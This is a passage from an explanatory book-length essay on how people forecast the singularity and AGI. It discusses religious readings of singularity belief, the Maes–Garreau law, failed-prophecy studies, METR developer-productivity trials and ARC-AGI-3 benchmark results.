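Some critics see the singularity as an old religious hope in technical language. In a 2007 column for the science-fiction magazine Locus, Cory Doctorow credited fellow novelist Ken MacLeod with calling it "the rapture of the nerds". Some evangelical Christians expect a Rapture, in which God suddenly takes believers up to heaven. The joke suggests that people expect a singularity because they have inherited a story about the end of the world, or because they don't want to die. If fear of death is the cause, it should affect the dates people predict, and researchers have checked whether it does.

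### Apocalyptic AI

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci uses the term "Apocalyptic AI" for popular-science books that promise immortality through "uploading", or copying a person's mind into a machine. The main books he studies are *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by Kurzweil. He compares them with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation.

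| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic writings | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A flawed present | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies make people learn slowly, forget and die |
| Imminent transformation | God will soon defeat evil, as he has planned | Evolving technology will soon, and inevitably, produce machines far more intelligent than people |
| Purified bodies | People receive angelic bodies | People move into machines and live as software |
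| A new kingdom | God rules a world without evil | Minds live in a virtual world and spread intelligence through the universe |
| Return of the dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them in enough detail to bring them back |

Uploading can save people from death only if a mind can leave its body. Moravec and Kurzweil think it can because they regard a person as a pattern in the brain. In their view, a perfect copy of that pattern would be as good as the original. The pattern has much the same role in their books as the soul has in Christianity.

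Most of these authors reject the God of Judaism and Christianity. Geraci argues that they still use the old themes of salvation, which give their books cultural authority. Kurzweil is fairly open about this. He has called the work a "spiritual quest" and written about the need for a new religion.

Geraci uses Japan to show that a different religious background can lead to different ideas about machines. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood, though he did not claim they would ever be conscious. In this view, robots are part of the existing sacred world rather than a means of bringing about a new one.

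In all three of their surveys, Grace and colleagues found that researchers educated in Asia gave earlier dates for AI than those educated in North America. This counts against the idea that Jewish and Christian traditions make people expect AI sooner, but it is only a rough test, because the surveys had no question about religion and "Asia" covers many countries besides Japan. The result doesn't contradict Geraci's main claim, which is about what people hope for. His account could explain why American authors promised eternal life in cyberspace, even if it doesn't explain why anyone chose 2029 as the date.

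His evidence of the books' influence is mixed. In his survey, 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of them, though this doesn't show that they believed what they read. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people said they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity, and most contributors thought a computer equal to the human brain was at least centuries away. Engineers evidently knew the ideas well by 2010, but many were unconvinced.

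### A god built by people

Scaruffi thinks the singularity "plays the history of religion backwards". In the religions he has in mind, a superhuman intelligence creates people, who can't understand it, whereas in the singularity, people create a superhuman intelligence they can't understand. In both, believers hope this intelligence will make them immortal. He argues that as belief in God declined, Western thinkers looked for the infinite in mathematics and science, and that their work led to the computer and made the infinite something for people to build.

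He also suggests why Americans were especially ready for this story. The United States already had apocalyptic preachers, conspiracy theories and UFO sightings. Many people had expected something momentous in the year 2000. Others then predicted that the world would end on 21 October 2011, based on the Bible, or on 21 December 2012, based on the Mayan calendar. Several older technologies had also disappointed people. Airlines had retired the only supersonic airliner, nuclear power had declined, and the internet was used largely for selling and entertainment. The prospect of intelligent machines reassured people that progress had not stopped.

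This might help explain why interest in the singularity grew in the United States after 2000, the period Scaruffi discusses. However, many leading AI researchers and companies were also American, which could have had the same effect. Scaruffi offers no evidence that people who were disappointed by other technologies expected a singularity sooner. Kurzweil is a clear counterexample, since he bases his forecast on the belief that technology in general is improving exponentially. The idea is also older than the disappointments and did not begin in America. Good, who was British, described the intelligence explosion in 1965.

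### How well the parallel fits today's forecasters

Geraci's description still fits Kurzweil closely. It fits many of the people who now make near-term forecasts less well.

| Feature of apocalyptic belief | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| The great change is near | Yes. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 |
| Life afterwards is beyond imagining | Yes. This is part of the definition of a singularity |
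| The outcome is certain | Mostly no. Forecasters usually give probabilities |
| The plan does not change | No. The AI Futures Project revises its dates regularly |
| Believers look forward to it | Kurzweil does, but Yudkowsky wants to prevent it |
| People gain new, immortal bodies | Kurzweil expects something similar, but definitions of AGI don't mention bodies |
| The good are saved and the wicked are not | No. Scaruffi points out that the machines either save everyone or kill everyone |

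The wish to prevent the event is an important difference. In the ancient texts, God has already decided the outcome, so nobody can stop it and the faithful have no reason to try. Yudkowsky once hoped to build a friendly superintelligence and now campaigns against building any superintelligence. He is more like a biblical prophet who warns of a disaster that people can still avert. In the Book of Jonah, for example, the people of Nineveh repent and God spares their city. A critic could still find a religious model for AI safety campaigners, but it would have to be a different one from Geraci's.

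A weakness of the religious comparison is that it fits almost anyone who expects superintelligence to matter. People who welcome it can be likened to believers in paradise, and people who fear it to prophets of doom.

Stating probabilities distinguishes singularity predictions from religious beliefs less than it seems to, because a person can put a number on a belief held for emotional reasons and make it look more carefully considered than it is. The important difference is whether the person revises the number when the evidence changes.

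### What a resemblance can show

In 1967 the World Health Organization set out to eradicate smallpox within ten years. Its campaigners, too, promised that an ancient cause of suffering would soon end and that people would live in healthier bodies in a better world. The last naturally occurring case was in 1977. The campaign's resemblance to a religious promise was no evidence either way about whether the vaccine would work.

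Zack Davis, a longtime member of the rationalist community, made a related argument in an August 2025 email to Cade Metz, a journalist writing a book about the movement. At seventeen, Davis had compared dreams of a technological utopia to religious stories of salvation, but he now considers the comparison a poor guide. He argues that if an intelligence explosion will really happen, the right concepts for describing it won't particularly resemble humanity's old fears and fantasies, even if the event could fulfil some of them.

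Davis also thinks the religious comparison can't explain who gained followers. Kurzweil's books fit the religious description better than Yudkowsky's essays do, but Yudkowsky had more influence on the people who went on to build AI. Davis suggests that technologists found Yudkowsky's writing on probability and reasoning more credible than promises of immortality. This is some evidence that religious appeal wasn't the main attraction, though it compares only two authors, who differed in many other ways. Davis adds that readers took the arguments as literal descriptions of reality, much like warnings about asteroids, but most religious believers also think their beliefs are literally true.

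Similar stories can also have a common cause. People in most societies fear death, so a religion and a group of engineers could each arrive at a promise of eternal life without one borrowing it from the other. To show that religious motives affect timelines, researchers would need to find differences between people who know equally much about AI:

- People raised in churches that expect the world to end soon should give earlier dates than their colleagues, even if they have since lost their faith.
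- People who badly want to live forever should give earlier dates than people who don't.
- If researchers randomly chose some participants and reminded them of their own death, those participants should move their dates earlier.
- Believers should accept evidence for an early date more readily than equally good evidence against it.

Geraci and Scaruffi offer no evidence of this kind. Their accounts are mainly useful for understanding the language and imagery people use to discuss the singularity.

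### Just in time to be saved

In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her male colleagues expected to upload their minds. For a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she collected public predictions of uploading and compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched for every forecaster.

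Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, turned this into a general claim in "The Maes-Garreau Point", a 2007 post on his blog, *The Technium*. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed a similar hope among writers on the singularity. According to the Maes–Garreau law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Many people use the name for the stronger claim that the predicted dates cluster near the end of that lifetime, which is closer to what Maes found.

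Maes did not keep her data, so nobody can check it. Kelly made a new chart of singularity predictions and found that half of them fell within the forecasters' lifetimes, assuming that everyone lived to 100. This only weakly supports her claim, because a 35-year-old who will live to 100 has 65 years left, enough time for most proposed dates, and the other half of the predictions still fell outside the forecasters' lifetimes. The result also depends heavily on the age chosen. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would see his predicted date of 2045 if he lived to 100, but that date is 27 years after his seventieth birthday.

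Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the stronger claim using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. For 55 of these, they could estimate how long the forecaster would live, so they calculated the number of years between the predicted arrival of AI and the forecaster's expected death. If the law were exactly right, the difference would always be zero.

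Only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. If the gaps between the predicted date and the expected death had been spread evenly over sixty years, about 17% would have fallen in that ten-year window by chance, so there is little sign of a cluster.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* used a later version of the same data to test whether people predict AI for the end of their own lives. If they did, and everyone expected to live to 80, a 30-year-old would expect AI in fifty years and a 60-year-old in twenty, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is almost no relation.

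These results are evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly affect predictions of human-level AI. AI Impacts points out that the law might still hold for uploading, which could directly save a person from death. The distinction matters little for people like Maes's colleagues, who expected the first superhuman AI to develop uploading almost immediately, but perhaps few of the forecasters in the database shared that hope.

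Kelly also suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they place the events they can imagine before it. Neither this nor the hope of rescue explains the recent forecasts with the earliest dates, such as 2027, very well. A healthy 30-year-old who wanted only to see the singularity, or to escape death, could be content with a date in the 2060s.

### Always twenty years away

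Armstrong and Sotala did find a different cluster. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. Waiting times followed much the same pattern in the database's 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI. In 1962, Good guessed that engineers would build an ultraintelligent machine in 1978, 16 years later.

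Under the Maes–Garreau claim, people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. For a 60-year-old who expects to live to 80, that is about twenty years away, which is also the usual prediction. A 30-year-old with the same life expectancy would predict about fifty years under that claim, but about twenty if he gave the usual answer. Evidence for the twenty-year pattern therefore isn't evidence that people are trying to escape death.

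A common explanation for predicting human-level AI in twenty years is that the date suits a researcher's career. The work seems relevant now, but nobody can show that the prediction was wrong until the researcher has moved on or retired. This could be true of some experts, but it doesn't explain why non-experts, who had no AI career to protect, gave similar answers. Armstrong and Sotala suspect that both groups used similar mental shortcuts. People judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and almost nobody who predicts human-level AI gets that feedback. Someone with little evidence may choose twenty years because it is soon enough to be interesting and leaves time for discoveries that nobody can yet describe.

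Forecasters can sometimes reasonably predict the same wait every time. If an event has a 3.4% chance of happening each year, it has an even chance of happening within twenty years. After ten years without it, a person who has learned nothing else should still say twenty years. An unchanging wait is suspicious when forecasters claim to be following steady progress towards a goal, because the wait should then get shorter.

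People who publish predictions are not a random sample of experts, and the data have other weaknesses:

- Armstrong alone reduced each prediction to a single year, usually taking the middle of any range. A remark such as "within thirty years" could mean a wait of 15 years or 30, depending on whether he read it as a range or an end date.
- The predictions concern somewhat different things, from AI slightly below human level to superintelligence.
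- Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, collected the predictions. They searched the literature systematically, but they were not neutral about the subject.

The database also ends before the rapid progress of the last decade. Since then, surveys of AI researchers have moved the expected date for HLMI closer. The median wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 years in 2023, a drop of 21 years in only seven. The 2023 wait falls within Armstrong and Sotala's cluster, as does the 24-year wait for AGI that the LEAP experts gave in 2026. But if researchers always predicted a wait of "about twenty years", the 2016 median would not have been 45.

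### When the date passes

The best-known study of a failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. Martin predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

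Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early that morning, Martin announced that, according to a new message, God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The psychologists reported that the committed members kept their faith and began trying to win converts, though they had previously avoided publicity. The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy finds it painful to admit that it was false. He can reduce the discomfort by reinterpreting the prophecy and persuading others to believe it, because their agreement makes it seem more likely to be true.

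In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Thomas Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that the book's central claims were false. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted flood. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had sent letters to editors and publishers, and members had told visiting teenagers that only 144,000 people would be saved. The group broke up soon after the prophecy failed. In 1955, Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a spacecraft to pick her up.

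The researchers had also interfered with the group, and so partly caused the behaviour that made the book famous. Martin's followers regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to arrive, he openly criticised Martin's first explanation and left the house. He later returned and announced that all his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that. Another observer pretended to receive messages from extraterrestrials.

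The historian Aaron Gulyas disputed some of Kelly's conclusions in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. He accepted that there were ethical problems but thought Kelly paid too little attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general. Martin went on channelling messages for decades under another name. Gulyas also thought flaws in this study did less damage to the theory of cognitive dissonance than Kelly believed.

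Other cases don't support the idea that a failed prophecy usually strengthens a group. Kelly (2025) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that scholars have overestimated how often groups survive, because groups that collapse leave fewer traces to study. Even among the cases scholars had described, he found that the group most often ended. Some groups do last, such as Jehovah's Witnesses, who have changed their calculations about the last days several times since the movement's founding (Chryssides, 2010, *How Prophecy Succeeds*).

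Kelly found that groups do better after a failed prediction when they base their predictions on a source that many people already accept, such as the Bible, than when they rely on one leader's revelations. AI forecasters use published data and arguments that outsiders also take seriously, so their community would probably survive a missed date. Its survival would be little evidence that the next date was any better.

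Singularity forecasters have handled their dates in different ways. Good replaced 1978 with a looser forecast long before the year arrived. Vinge's talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), given 23 years before the end of his predicted period, discussed futures in which he turned out to be wrong. His choice of subject suggests that he could tolerate doubt about his prediction.

Kurzweil's way of judging his predictions is closer to religious reinterpretation. In 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86%, but *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates were much lower. Part of the disagreement is about what he meant. He had predicted that computers would disappear by 2010. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* objected that, if he did not mean this literally, he had predicted little more than that digital devices would become smarter, smaller and more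 popular. Laughead similarly reinterpreted a failed prediction when he suggested, after the saucers did not come, that perhaps "our spirits" had been lifted. But many forecasters with no interest in immortality also grade themselves generously, so this habit is not good evidence of a religious motive.

The AI Futures Project says it intends to revise its timelines regularly as new evidence arrives. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reminded readers of its promise to update "in both directions", and the project has moved its dates both earlier and later. A prophet whose date has passed can only choose a later one, but Sarma and colleagues found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates over the previous five years. Most of these changes were therefore not attempts to rescue a failed prediction.

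A forecaster who changes the date every few months may never have to face a failure. The solution is to record the old forecasts and score them. Suppose one person gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 40%. If it doesn't arrive, the first had given that result a 10% chance and the second 60%, so the evidence favours the second forecast by six to one. The miss doesn't prove that the first person's reasoning was bad, but it is a good reason to trust it less.

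Warnings are harder to score, because a warning can prevent the disaster it predicts. Martin's followers could believe that their goodness had stopped the flood. AI safety campaigners may one day say that their efforts prevented a catastrophe, and they could be right. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 applies only if nobody deliberately slows development, but outsiders can at least check whether a government or company has done so. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher or a deliberate slowdown, the forecast will have been wrong.

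## How people judge machine and human abilities

Many people change their estimate of when a singularity will happen after seeing what a new AI system can do, but getting from one result to a date takes several judgements. A lawyer who watches a model draft a good contract in a minute might infer that it understands contract law, decide that it is about as good as her junior colleagues, remember how poor last year's model was, and guess when a model will match her. She could be wrong in either direction at each step, so two lawyers could watch the same demonstration and give dates decades apart.

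| Judgement | How people overrate machines | How people underrate machines |
|---|---|---|
| What did the machine do? | They see only the best of many attempts | They try an old or free model |
| What general ability does it have? | They assume it has every skill that a person with this one would have | They take one silly mistake as proof that it has no ability |
| How does it compare with people? | They compare it with a beginner | They compare it with the best expert, or with someone who never errs |
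| How fast will it improve? | They expect a sudden jump to repeat | They expect today's failure to be permanent |

### From one performance to a general ability

In a 2017 essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned against inferring a machine's competence from its performance. People routinely make this inference about one another, and it usually works because human skills tend to occur in familiar combinations. If a stranger says a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, a listener can assume the stranger also knows roughly how far a frisbee flies and that it is not food. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the same caption but could not answer questions about either fact.

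Current models could easily answer Brooks's questions about frisbees, but they still combine skills in ways that people usually don't. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. A person who could do that could probably also handle ordinary office work. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, including the two models that lead the group's general index of capabilities. None of the six met the group's standard for an employee.

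Evaluators state which abilities a result covers to try to keep people from assuming it applies to others. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results. METR was uncertain whether the new model could fully automate AI research, but thought it probably could not. Someone who heard only the first judgement might expect an intelligence explosion within months.

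Fluent language makes it easier to believe that a machine understands what it says. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what a user typed and fitted them into stock replies, so a user who mentioned their mother might be asked to say more about their family. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that he had spent months writing the program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The tendency to read understanding into fluent text is now called the ELIZA effect.

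ELIZA could do almost nothing except keep a conversation going. A current model can also write working software, so a user who treats it as though it understands a request will often predict its behaviour correctly. But its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones, so a pleasant conversation is poor evidence of how well the model would do a job, especially if the user can't check the answers.

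The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop counting a task as intelligence once a machine can do it, which leads people to underrate machines. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather discuss poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining up to 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess. Many people concluded that winning at chess needed less intelligence than they had thought.

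The AI effect is the tendency to decide that a task doesn't need real intelligence once a machine can do it. Believers in a near-term singularity often call this moving the goalposts, but doubters had good reason to change their minds about chess, because Deep Blue showed that a narrow method was enough to play it well. The AI effect is a mistake when someone discounts every success, whatever method the machine used. Suppose a woman lists ten tasks that need real intelligence, and machines learn to do six of them. By her original list, machines can do 60% of the tasks. If she crosses off each task once machines can do it, they can do none of the four that remain, and she will see no progress however many tasks they master.

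### What knowledge about AI changes

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies of how people's actual knowledge of AI relates to their willingness to use it. People who knew less about AI tended to be more willing to use it, but the findings were more complicated than less knowledgeable people simply being more impressed by AI.

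In one study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI. They then rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a five-point scale from not using it to handing in its text unchanged. Students with ten more correct answers scored about half a point lower on this scale. Although 42% of the students failed a simple attention check, the result remained significant when the researchers excluded them.

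Most people expect the opposite, that those who know more about AI will want to use it more. In the researchers' online poll of 301 people, 64% thought so. All 36 senior executives they asked at a European insurance company would have aimed new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

Tully and colleagues attribute the result to awe. Someone who doesn't know how a program can rate the funniness of a joke may feel that it must have a sense of humour, and find that magical. Someone who knows that the program matches patterns is less amazed. To test this explanation, they asked 1,006 people whether they would prefer AI or a person to do various tasks. People who knew less about AI were keener to use it for tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, while people who knew more were keener to use it for other tasks.

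People can be in awe of AI without having a high opinion of what it can do. In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI found it more magical but rated it *less* capable, and they also feared its effects on humanity more. Among these participants, a sense of magic did not generally come with an inflated view of AI's abilities. Stressing the "magic" of AI could still make customers overestimate it, as the American Marketing Association (2025) suggested in a summary of the research.

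None of the researchers asked people for a timeline, but one team came close by comparing a measure of AI expertise in 27 countries with a 2021 opinion poll. In countries with less expertise, more people agreed that AI products would profoundly change their daily lives within three to five years. This is a comparison between countries, so it can't show that the less knowledgeable people within each country held this view. Countries with less expertise may also differ in other ways, such as how fast people expect life to change in general.

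The lower ratings of capability fit better with the LEAP survey, in which the American public expected AI to master long software tasks seven years later than experts did. Knowing little about AI may therefore make people more eager to use it, or more likely to expect changes in daily life, without making them expect superhuman machines sooner. To find out whether knowledge itself changes forecasts, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen group how AI works and ask all participants for their predicted dates before and after the teaching.

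### What experience of using AI changes

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that using AI does not always correct these misjudgements, even among experts judging how much it helps their own work. In METR's trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

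The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools at the time. They recorded their screens and logged their own hours, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

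Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced the time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted that AI would reduce the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

The measured slowdown came from the developers' own logs, which makes their belief more surprising. But no developer did the same task both with and without AI, so each had to guess how long a task would have taken otherwise. Waiting for a model to write code may also feel quicker than writing it, because it takes less effort. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, but these don't fully explain why the developers failed to notice it.

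The trial included only sixteen developers, fewer than half of whom had used Cursor before. AI was also at a disadvantage because the projects were mature, with more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew them very well. The trial is good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, but it is badly out of date as a measure of current AI, and doubters who still cite the 19% slowdown for that purpose underrate today's systems.

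METR began a similar trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the original group now took 18% less time with AI, and that 47 new ones took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR considered them unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

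If the missing tasks were the ones where AI helped most, the true speed-up was larger than the trial showed. METR thought this likely and believed that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier. This reasoning relies partly on the developers' own sense of where AI helps, which had misled the first group. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have kept some people from taking part.

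Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Speed and value differ because AI makes some unimportant jobs very quick. A researcher may build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but if she would not have built it without AI, she has gained much less than a week's worth of useful work.

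METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They may have known about the earlier trial and corrected for it, or overcorrected. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more measures. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

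In the newest experiment, nobody had to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is strong evidence that Fable 5 is more useful than Opus 4.6 on one task with an easily measured result. It doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, or how much faster a whole laboratory would work.

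A developer who correctly judges how much AI speeds up his own work can still misjudge how much it speeds up his company's. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised programmers' productivity by more than they raised the firms' software output. With AI agents, code review slowed the work because colleagues took longer to check changes and sent more of them back. Someone who assumes that doubling the speed of coding would double the speed of AI research makes a similar mistake, unless AI also takes over the checking.

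These results matter for timelines because some forecasts use insiders' impressions as data. For example, one of the AI Futures Project's methods extrapolated from employees' estimates of their own speed-up. METR's experiments show that experts can honestly report a speed-up when they were in fact slowed down, though not that such estimates are always too high. A forecast based on these estimates therefore needs support from measured results.

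### What people think human ability is

A forecaster also needs some idea of how the human mind works. People who think it works like a computer have a reason to expect that engineers could eventually build an equivalent. They might still think this will take two centuries, so the belief is more likely to affect whether they expect it to happen at all than when. In a poll at Dartmouth's 2006 AI conference, 41% of respondents answered "never".

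Some arguments against the computer model of the mind have little bearing on a singularity. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a man who followed rules for manipulating Chinese characters could give sensible written answers without understanding Chinese, and that a computer running a program was in the same position. Even if he was right, a machine's answers could still be useful, and machines that designed better machines without understanding anything would still cause an intelligence explosion.

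The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that machines can't do everything mathematicians can, because mathematicians can see the truth of some statements that no fixed set of computational rules could prove. Most logicians and computer scientists rejected this, partly because human mathematicians also make mistakes and can't be sure that their own reasoning is consistent. AI systems have since helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. This doesn't refute Penrose's argument in its strict form, but machines can evidently contribute to a great deal of original research despite any such limit.

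Other doubts concern skills that people can't put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell," and one of his examples was recognising a face. Hubert Dreyfus used a similar idea to criticise AI from the 1960s onwards. He argued that experts act on intuition that comes from having a body and living among other people, and that no list of rules could capture it.

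This was a strong objection to the AI of Dreyfus's time, when engineers mostly wrote down rules for programs to follow. Machine learning weakened it, because a neural network can learn to recognise faces from millions of examples without anyone stating the rule. But the network needs those examples, and the internet contains a vast amount of text and code but far less information about how a loose joint feels to a plumber. Moravec had noted in *Mind Children* that it was easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

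Someone who regards bodily skill as central to human ability will tend to give a later date for machines that do "every task" than for machines that do office work. Part of the disagreement about AGI may be about whether it must include physical work such as plumbing. People who expect an early singularity can reply that AI research is mostly done at a computer, so an intelligence explosion could begin before robots can do physical work well.

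Whether a machine seems to have reached human level also depends on which people it is compared with. A free translation program may translate Finnish into Korean better than nearly everyone, because very few people know both languages, but worse than a professional who knows both. The survey definitions of AGI and HLMI at least set a standard for comparison, but people discussing "human-level AI" often don't state one.

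### Other people's jobs first

People seem to hold machines to a higher standard in work they know well. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2016, 65% of American adults expected that within 50 years robots and computers would do much of the work people do now, but 80% of workers expected their own jobs to still exist in much the same form then. Many of these workers could be right, since some jobs will last longer than others, but it is unlikely that 80% of workers hold the jobs that will last.

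AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a similar pattern of answers. They expected truck driving and retail sales to become automatable fairly soon, but surgery and AI research much later.

AI researchers probably gave a later date for automating their own work than for truck driving and shop work because people know the parts of their own jobs that outsiders don't see. A researcher knows that much of the job is deciding which odd results deserve a week's attention, but may think of truck driving as staying in a lane. A truck driver knows that the job also involves securing loads, handling icy yards and dealing with customers who aren't there to sign. If so, the researchers may have been as wrong in giving early dates for trucks and shops as in giving a late one for themselves. Pride could also explain their answers, as could a correct judgement that research is harder to automate.

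Changes between surveys offer a little evidence on whether pride makes people expect their own job to be automated later. Grace and colleagues reported that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later automation dates for truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons than those surveyed in 2016, but an earlier date for AI researchers. If pride had shaped their forecasts regardless of the evidence, they probably would not have given their own job an earlier date while giving the other three later ones. A better test would ask truck drivers, surgeons and AI researchers about all three jobs. If familiarity makes a job seem hard to automate, each group should give its own job a later date than the other two groups give it.

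The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on automating AI research in particular. Someone who expects AI research to be among the last jobs automated should therefore expect any explosion to come late, after most other work has changed. The AI Futures Project instead expects AI research to be automated first and most other work soon afterwards.

### ARC-AGI-3, from March to November 2026

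ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it. People can solve all the games, but the best AI models scored under 1% at launch, so a sceptic could reasonably cite the games as something that people did easily and AI could barely do.

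| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores for the two earliest models come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups, which differ in the software around the model. The standard setup is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

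This difference in memory has a large effect. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on the standard setup and 96.7% on the adapted one. OpenAI had argued in July that the test setup was lowering its earlier models' scores. ARC Prize considers the standard setup a way to compare models on equal terms, and the adapted one a way to measure what a model can do with its maker's tools. It now publishes both scores, and thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard setup.

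GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score spread without mention of the setup that produced it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different setup. In a like-for-like comparison, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still a large jump, so doubters who dismissed the whole result because of the mistake would also have been wrong.

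ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public, without choosing them for their skill at puzzles. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra with the adapted setup needed fewer moves than the median among people who completed the level. The median excluded people who gave up, so it was a somewhat higher standard than the average person's performance. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that AI might solve the games but would need far more exploration than people. It acknowledged that the best models no longer fit this expectation.

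### Different conclusions from the same scores

According to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the arrival of GPT-6 Astra to mean that AGI was here. ARC Prize called the model's result on its games meaningful progress but declined to call the model AGI. It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so this was not a case of the AI effect.

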